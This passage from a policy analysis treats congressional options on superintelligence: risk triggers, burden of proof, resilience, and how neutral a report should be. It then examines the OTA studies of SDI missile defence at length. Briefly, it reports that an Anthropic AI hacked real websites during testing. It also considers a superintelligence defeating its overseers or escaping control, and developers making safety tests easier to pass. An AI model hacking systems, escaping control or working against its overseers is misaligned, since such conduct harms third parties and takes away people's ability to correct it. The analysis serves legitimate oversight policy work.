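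Triggers can fail because people notice the event too late, as Anthropic did when its AI hacked real websites. Legislating also takes time. Suppose investigators need four months to confirm an event and Congress needs a year to pass a law. If the trigger only prompts Congress to start work, the event must happen at least 16 months before the harm. If Congress has already passed the law and the trigger activates it, four months may be enough.

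People may also dispute whether the event has happened. In the case of the hacked websites, Anthropic could argue for the lowest warning level because the AI was undergoing tests. An owner of one of the websites could argue for the second-highest level, whose signs include measurable harm. If a panel graded a list of real incidents before the law took effect, later judges could compare new cases with them.

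Even a clear threshold can be changed, as Anthropic's have been, and a developer close to one has a lot of money at stake. False alarms add to the pressure to raise it. Suppose 2 per cent of new systems are dangerous, and a threshold catches 80 per cent of those but also stops 5 per cent of safe ones. Among 1,000 systems it would stop 16 dangerous ones and 49 safe ones, so about three out of four alarms would be false. Officials might well respond by raising the threshold, even though it was working as designed. Congress could make this harder by writing the threshold into statute, so that changing it required a vote, but a badly drafted threshold would then also be harder to fix.

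### Who has to prove what

Given the original losses, developers would justify permission by showing that the danger is below about 0.4 per cent, and a government would justify a ban by showing that it is above about 3.4 per cent. Experts' estimates range from well below 0.4 per cent to well above 3.4 per cent, so at present neither side can prove its case to the other's satisfaction, and whichever side has the burden of proof will probably lose.

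Max Tegmark, the physicist who helped find the gap in the collider argument and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants developers to bear the burden of proof. In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate hosted by Shapira, he argues that makers of drugs, aircraft and reactors all have to satisfy independent experts before they sell or build anything. Under his proposal, society would define the harms it will not accept, and companies would have to show that the risk of each was small enough. He thinks such a law would not need to define superintelligence.

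One of Tegmark's examples is thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. Tegmark says it damaged more than 100,000 American babies, but the worldwide total was closer to 10,000, and very few were American because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, had refused to approve it. The true story supports the argument better, since the maker had failed to show that the drug was safe and Kelsey did not have to prove that it was harmful.

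Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, replies that regulators don't ask anyone to prove a negative. Aircraft manufacturers have to show that particular parts meet particular standards, such as those for the composition of the turbines, rather than prove that a plane will never crash. Ball doubts that anyone could write such standards for a system that can do almost anything. He also expects that a regulator with powers this broad would go beyond preventing catastrophes, because industries threatened by AI would press it to block systems that eliminate jobs.

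Tegmark's reactor example shows how demanding the standard could be. In his account, a company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it can start building. Showing this from an operating record with 95 per cent confidence would take about 30,000 reactor-years without a meltdown, so engineers rely on models built from data on pumps, valves and pipes. There is no comparable data on how a superintelligence would fail, so a similar standard would amount to a ban until someone developed a much better theory of control. Tegmark might be content with that, but legislators should know that the standard would have this effect before they vote for it.

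Ball makes three further arguments against a ban:

- It could outlaw systems that would be very useful and not dangerous. Ball expects AI by about 2030 that has largely solved mathematics and reasons about law better than any person, without posing the risks Tegmark fears.
- Researchers can't find out whether superintelligence is safe by speculating. They have to build at least large parts of it in a confined setting.
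- If only an approved group may do that work, the group has a monopoly on a very powerful technology, which could be dangerous in itself.

The first argument is about how much would be lost by prohibiting a safe system, and it could be right even if Ball's date is too early. The second supports a research exemption more than open permission, and an assessor could ask which safety questions researchers can still answer with existing models. The third is a real drawback of such an exemption and belongs in the analysis of any ban that includes one.

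Ball would rely largely on liability, under which companies pay for harm they cause through recklessness or gross negligence. Tegmark objects that companies would have nobody to pay if everyone were dead. Ball concedes that liability would not help in that case, and that risks larger than a company's assets are a classic reason for other kinds of public policy. Their disagreement is narrower than the debate's title suggests. Ball gives extinction a low probability because nobody has shown persuasively how it would happen, while Tegmark wants companies to show that it would not.

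In a letter to GAO, the House Science Committee (2026) quoted White House guidance from 2020 that puts the burden on the regulator. Before regulating, an agency must identify the problem and consider whether regulation is justified. This rule is reasonable for harms that leave evidence before they become serious, but it gives little help with a harm that might leave none until it is too late to act.

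### Resilience as an option

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, reject both the race to superintelligence and the defence of institutions as they are. They expect AI to transform society, but more slowly than its capabilities improve, because people and organisations take time to change. They observe that many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics both assume superintelligence would overcome every obstacle, so the executives hurry to build it and the critics concentrate on slowing it down.

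Kapoor and colleagues give medicine as an example. Even if AI discovers drugs much faster, clinical trials will still take years. They ask whether testing could become faster and more efficient, a question that defenders of existing institutions tend not to pursue. They apply the same thinking to the dangers of AI. Because they expect highly capable models to stay widely available, they want defences that do not depend on keeping AI out of the wrong hands or on every developer getting its AI's goals right. They call resilience the most neglected of these defences and want it to become central. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object to preserving the status quo for its own sake.

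A committee needs to define resilience in terms of measures it can fund. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, apply the idea to critical infrastructure and find that AI adoption is growing faster than the ability to guard against its risks. A power company, for instance, could keep manual controls and staff trained to use them, so that it could disconnect a faulty AI without cutting off its customers.

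Congress could combine resilience with most other options. Suppose it permits superintelligence but funds a resilience programme that costs 1 unit, when the possible loss is 1,000 units. The programme is worth funding if the probability of danger multiplied by the share of harm the programme prevents is above 0.1 per cent. If the probability of danger is 1.7 per cent, the programme has to prevent about 6 per cent of the harm. If the probability is 0.12 per cent, it has to prevent about 83 per cent.

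By that calculation, sceptics about superintelligence have less reason to spend money on resilience than people who fear it. But the example leaves out ordinary cyberattacks and accidents, and preventing those could justify the whole cost. It is harder to judge how well resilience would work against a system that could out-plan its overseers. Manual controls might not help much if the system had anticipated them. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that any AI would escape real-world bottlenecks so easily. Someone who disagrees with them will see resilience as a useful addition to a ban or staging, but a poor substitute for either.

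### Does a neutral menu evade the decision?

After a year's work, an assessor may know more about superintelligence than anyone in Congress, so a report that lists policy options without recommending one can look evasive. The list may also favor one side in practice, because the law stays as it is if members can't agree. A report that leaves everyone equally undecided therefore tends to help those who prefer no new law.

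The usual reply is that the choice belongs to elected members. The Belfer Center (2024), a research centre at Harvard, lists "Policy Options, Not Answers" among the pillars of effective technology assessment. GAO explains that different options serve different goals, and that policymakers can choose according to their own. In the worked example, an assessor can investigate the probability and some of the losses. But expertise in AI does not show how many delayed cures a given reduction in the risk of extinction would justify, or whether to minimise expected loss or the largest regret. Voters can remove members of Congress, but not assessors, for getting those judgements wrong.

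The reply is right about values, but it doesn't excuse vagueness about facts. An assessor can report, without endorsing anything, that on the stated losses staging can be the best choice only if it prevents more than 30 per cent of the harm. The report can also conclude that a proposed trigger depends on a measurement nobody knows how to make, or that a domestic ban would achieve nothing if foreign developers were certain to cause the same harm. GAO's rule forbids a single overall ranking, but it allows all of these findings.

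A menu of options is evasive if it doesn't help a member choose between them. Suppose a member thinks the danger is about 1 per cent and accepts the original losses. A report that says only that every option has advantages and drawbacks is no use to that member. If the report gives the thresholds, the member can see that these views favour staged permission, and that the answer would change if they put the danger above 3.4 per cent.

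An assessor can also analyse the default, "no new law", as fully as the other options, including the point at which it would rule some of them out. For example, if an approval system would take two years to set up and a committee wanted it running by the end of 2029, Congress would have to pass the law by the end of 2027, whether or not the experts had settled their dispute.

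## A past case: the US Congress and space-based missile defence

In March 1983 President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars" to its critics, studied lasers, particle beams and small rockets, many of them to be based in orbit, that might destroy Soviet missiles in flight. Congress had to decide how much to spend on a weapon system that nobody had built. Experts disagreed about whether it could work, and the Pentagon, which wanted the money, held most of the technical secrets. OTA published three studies of the idea between 1984 and 1988.

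### Ashton Carter's paper

OTA hired Ashton Carter, a physicist and former employee, to write the first study. He had full access to classified research but thought he could give an adequate picture without it, because the physics was well known and the designs were too vague for secret details to matter. In *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, Carter (1984) judged the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defence "so remote that it should not serve as the basis of public expectation" or of national policy.

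The administration had not set a technical standard, so Carter chose one. He counted a defence as near-perfect if it let through no more than 100 megatons, about 1 per cent of the Soviet arsenal. This standard was very lenient, since 5 megatons on the ten largest American cities could kill several million people. The leniency strengthened his negative finding, because a defence that failed this standard would also fail any stricter one.

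Carter accepted that nobody could prove what future technology could not do, so he reasoned from features that any such defence would share. The best time to hit a missile is while its engines are burning, before it releases its warheads. America's MX missile burned for three minutes, until it reached a height of 200 km. Studies for the Pentagon had found that a missile of about the same size, carrying a quarter less payload, could finish burning in under a minute, at 80 to 90 km, where the air would still block some kinds of beam. Soviet engineers could therefore use existing rocket technology to greatly weaken a defence that had not yet been built.

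He also showed why cities are much harder to defend than missile silos. Suppose an attacker sends ten warheads at ten silos, one at each, and the defender needs to save only one silo. One perfect interceptor is enough. If the targets are ten cities and the defender has to save them all, the attacker can send all ten warheads at any one of them. Each city then needs ten interceptors of its own, or 100 in total. If the attacker doubles the number of warheads, the silo defender has to buy one more interceptor and the city defender 100 more. (This applies to interceptors based near their targets, not to weapons in orbit that attack missiles soon after launch.)

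Supporters of SDI pointed out that experts had been wrong before. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger quoted Admiral William Leahy, who said in 1945 that the atomic bomb would never go off. Carter replied that the bomb's designers had to overcome only the laws of nature, whereas the Soviet Union would adapt to defeat a missile defence. A breakthrough might also help the attacker as much as the defender. The defence would get no practice, unlike the air-defence crews of the Second World War, who improved from one raid to the next.

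He drew a firm conclusion only about near-perfect defence. He left open whether a partial defence, for example of missile silos, was worth having, because the answer depended on disputed views about nuclear strategy.

### The Pentagon's demand

The fullest contemporary account of the quarrel that followed is *Reassessing the Office of Technology* (Warner, 1984), a hostile report written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Warner reports that Deputy Defense Secretary William Taft asked OTA on 4 June 1984 to withdraw the paper, after the department had complained of "numerous errors" and "false conclusions". OTA's director, John Gibbons, asked three outsiders to review both the paper and the Pentagon's criticisms: the physicist Charles Townes, the retired Air Force general Glenn Kent and William Perry, a former undersecretary of defence. They commended the paper and advised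 Gibbons not to withdraw it, and he took their advice.

Warner objects that all three were unsympathetic to missile defence. He has a point about Townes, who had called a perfect defence "quite impractical" in the press a year earlier. But Townes also advised Weinberger and had led two Pentagon task forces, so he was hardly hostile to the department. Perry and Carter both later became defence secretary. A better criticism is that the reviewers gave Gibbons their verdicts by telephone. Published reviews, printed alongside the Pentagon's objections, would have let legislators judge the dispute.

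The complaint about secrecy was more serious. According to Warner, an Army official warned Carter and his OTA supervisor that the draft contained sensitive material belonging to other offices, but they published it without formal clearance. A scientist at the Livermore weapons laboratory complained that the paper revealed protected ideas. Senator Orrin Hatch, who sat on OTA's congressional board, asked the Senate Ethics Committee to investigate.

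The board had never approved the paper. OTA's rules required approval only for full assessments and for spending above $30,000, and Carter's paper cost $29,700. Yet Gibbons read long passages from it to a Senate committee, and many people took it for OTA's official verdict. Warner's criticism of this is fair whether or not Carter's physics was right.

### The 1985 report: what each policy had to assume

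The board met in March 1984, a month before Carter's paper came out, and ordered a full assessment. At the meeting Senator Ted Stevens, the vice-chairman, worried that Gibbons might be "setting the stage for the destruction" of OTA by taking on such a partisan subject.

The advisory panel had 21 members, including the chairman. Some worked at weapons laboratories or for contractors such as Lockheed and Rockwell. The panel also included Robert McNamara, a former defence secretary, and Gerard Smith, who had led the negotiations for the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Carter was a member, and so was the physicist Frederick Seitz, who had co-signed a letter attacking Carter's paper. Warner counted about four opponents of SDI on the panel for every sympathiser, though he does not show how he classified them. Members did not have to endorse the report, and it does not record who disagreed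 with what.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985) set out to "illuminate, rather than adjudicate" the debate. It examined how several hypothetical levels of defence would each affect a crisis if both superpowers had it.

| What the defences could protect | Likely effect in a crisis |
|---|---|
| Some missile silos | More stable, if vulnerable silos had been tempting an attacker |
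| Either most silos or most cities, but not both | Possibly very unstable, because each side might think it could survive only by striking first |
| Most silos and some cities | Stable, because striking first would gain little |
| Nearly everything | Neither side could gain by attacking |

The second row is the most useful because it shows that a better defence could make war more likely. A legislator who asked only whether the technology would work could have missed this.

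The report offered Congress five research programmes. Congress could fund SDI as proposed, deploy existing technology at once, aim for deployment by the mid-1990s, study advanced technology more slowly with no deployment date, or combine slower research with preparations for a simple defence in case the Soviet Union broke the treaty.

OTA listed the assumptions that each of the main policies behind these programmes depended on. The administration's plan assumed that Soviet leaders would eventually see that building more missiles was futile and agree to deep cuts. Most observers expected them to begin by building more missiles. The policy of deploying at once assumed that existing technology was good enough and cheap. Its advocates had estimated that a first system would cost about $13 billion, while the Pentagon estimated $50 billion to $75 billion or more for a comparable one.

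OTA declined to choose among the programmes but still reached firm findings. It concluded that assuring the survival of the American population appeared impossible if the Soviet Union was determined to prevent it. It also reported that it could find nobody who could propose a plausible agreement for moving safely from relying on missiles to relying on defences.

### The 1988 report: software nobody could test

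In a spending law for 1986, Congress told the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to study whether the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was feasible, whether it could survive an attack and whether anyone could write its software. By then the programme's managers had a fairly specific first phase in mind, with hundreds of satellites, each carrying about ten small rockets, and thousands more rockets on the ground. OTA's *SDI* (1988) estimated that this first phase might destroy anywhere from a few Soviet warheads to a modest fraction of them.

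On software, OTA found a "significant probability" that the system would fail catastrophically the first time anyone used it in a war. It defined catastrophic failure as a loss of at least 90 per cent of expected performance, which would mean that a system designed to stop 10,000 warheads stopped 1,000 at most. There was no software to examine, so OTA asked what had made other large systems dependable. It compared SDI with the telephone network, which SDI's supporters often cited as proof that such software was possible, and with Safeguard, a simpler missile defence that the United States had shut down in 1976.

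| Source of confidence | SDI | Safeguard | Telephone network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and heavy use | No | No | Yes |
| Predictable surroundings | No | No | Yes |
| Failures cost little | No | No | Yes |
| Stable requirements | No | Yes | Yes |
| Well-understood predecessors | No | Yes | Yes |

Even the telephone network depended on repairs after installation. Engineers who worked on it told Congress that new software went into service with about one error in every thousand lines, despite extensive testing. At that rate, 10 million lines of code would start with about 10,000 errors. Most might be harmless, but nobody would know which were harmful. The Soviet Union could also force changes to the missile-defence software by inventing new countermeasures, and each change could introduce new errors.

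SDI's managers replied that the problems were manageable and that the armed forces had deployed other systems, such as the Minuteman missile, without testing them completely. OTA printed this reply beside its finding. OTA's advisory panel included David Parnas, a computer scientist who had resigned from a Pentagon panel because he thought the software could never be trustworthy, and Gerold Yonas, SDI's former chief scientist.

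The weakest part of the finding is the phrase "significant probability". OTA defined the failure precisely, but it explained this phrase only as a probability large enough to take seriously.

OTA gave Congress a classified version in August 1987 but could not publish until the following May. The Pentagon refused to release three chapters on countermeasures and on whether the satellites would survive an attack. OTA printed only the chapters' contents lists and main conclusions. It protested that the deleted material would have told adversaries nothing new and that withholding it stifled public debate. As with Anthropic's redactions, readers could see where material was missing but could not check the reasoning it contained.

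### Did the conclusions hold up?

The administration ended SDI in 1993 without putting any weapons in orbit, and nobody has since built a near-perfect defence against a large nuclear arsenal. This fits Carter's judgement but supports it less than it seems to, because Congress never paid for the full programme and the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, so nobody found out how far Soviet engineers would have gone to defeat the system. President Trump's Golden Dome plan, announced in 2025, has revived the idea of interceptors in orbit.

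The Pentagon's own advisers shared some of OTA's doubts about the first phase. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that a panel under Robert Everett had advised replacing it with ground-based rockets, which would be cheaper and easier to deploy but much less effective. Everett's group, the Strategic Defense Milestone Panel (1988), met that February and March and heard briefings from SDI's managers. Its members may have read OTA's classified report, so their agreement with OTA may not be fully independent.

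The software finding was never tested directly, but a much simpler system, the Patriot missile, provided some evidence for it. In 1991, during the first war in which the Patriot was used, a timing error in one battery's software prevented the battery from tracking an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers.

Supporters saw the outcome differently. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archive* (2023) reprints a 1993 article in which two former directors of the programme, Henry Cooper and James Abrahamson, describe the benefits of its roughly $30 billion in spending. OTA's 1988 report had also found broad agreement that significant parts of the research were in the national interest.

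### Did Congress use the reports?

Members of Congress cited OTA's work. Senator Larry Pressler released Carter's paper at a press conference as evidence that beam weapons offered little hope of ending the nuclear threat. Congress also spent less than the administration wanted. The 1985 plan was to spend about $33 billion in six years, but the total had reached only about $30 billion after roughly ten, a little over half the planned yearly rate. Nobody can say how much of the difference was due to OTA, because budget deficits and support for the 1972 treaty also held spending down. Congress still supported missile defence in the late 1990s, when Republicans added hundreds of millions of dollars for less ambitious systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Blasts Anti-Missile Defense Program*.

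Congress ordered the 1988 study by law after the quarrel over Carter's paper, which is the best evidence that OTA kept its standing. Later writers disagree about how much the missile-defence studies harmed the office in the long term. The journalist Chris Mooney argued in *The Republican War on Science* (2005) that they helped turn conservatives against it. Bruce Bimber, a political scientist who interviewed OTA staff and congressional aides for *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), put more weight on the new majority's need for a visible cut in 1995. Stevens's fear was reasonable, but OTA lasted another 11 years, so it is hard to blame its closure mainly on these reports.

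### What carries over to superintelligence

OTA's reasoning about software is the part of its SDI analysis that best applies to superintelligence. An assessor could ask the same questions about any scheme for controlling such a system. Nobody would have used the scheme on a superintelligence before, each new model could change what the scheme had to do, and a failure could be disastrous. Today's models, the predecessors of a superintelligence, are in heavy use, but nobody fully understands how they work. An assessor could reasonably conclude that no test available beforehand would justify high confidence in the controls, without predicting that they would fail.

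Carter's argument about a hostile opponent applies only partly to superintelligence. He could assume that the Soviet Union would try to defeat an American defence, but experts disagree about whether a superintelligence would try to defeat its overseers. The argument is therefore a good reason to doubt a developer's assurance of safety, but it does not show that the danger is real. His warning that working components do not make a working system also applies to people who infer from impressive test scores that superintelligence is close.

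The disputes also suggest some rules for running a study. Warner proposed that OTA print dissenting comments from its panels and replies from the agencies concerned, and both would have improved these reports. He also wanted panels to be able to veto a report they considered biased or inaccurate, but that would have let people with a stake in the programme suppress a report. An assessor of superintelligence could print dissents and replies without giving panels a veto, and could agree with developers beforehand on who will settle disputes over secrets.

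Even an assessor with access to secrets may not get the full picture, because a sponsor can leave out facts that would make a result look less impressive. GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* examined a successful 1984 interceptor test and found no evidence that the Pentagon had deceived Congress about whether the technology was feasible. The interceptor probably hit its target, but the Pentagon had made the target easier for the interceptor's sensor to find and had not disclosed this. An assessor who hears that an AI passed a safety test should likewise ask what the developer did to make passing easier.

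### What does not carry over

SDI's goal was vague at first, but by 1988 its managers had described particular satellites and rockets, and analysts could test the design against a known adversary. They knew the Soviet Union had about 1,400 long-range land-based missiles and roughly how long their engines burned. Nobody can describe a superintelligence in such detail. Physics limits how much computing power a company can run, but analysts can infer little from it about what goals a system would have.

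Congress could also cancel SDI if it failed its peacetime tests, and the main loss would have been money. Deployment would have been harder to undo, as Carter warned, because the Soviet Union would probably have built defences of its own. It was reasonable to fund research first and decide about deployment later. A superintelligence that escaped control during a test, however, might leave nobody able to cancel it. Because the research itself may be dangerous, Congress might have to decide about superintelligence before the most informative experiments take place.

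Finally, the government was SDI's only buyer, so Congress could slow the programme by appropriating less. Private companies pay for frontier AI, so Congress would have to pass a law to slow its development. That development therefore continues if members cannot agree on a law about superintelligence, whereas SDI would have stalled if they had been unable to agree on new spending.
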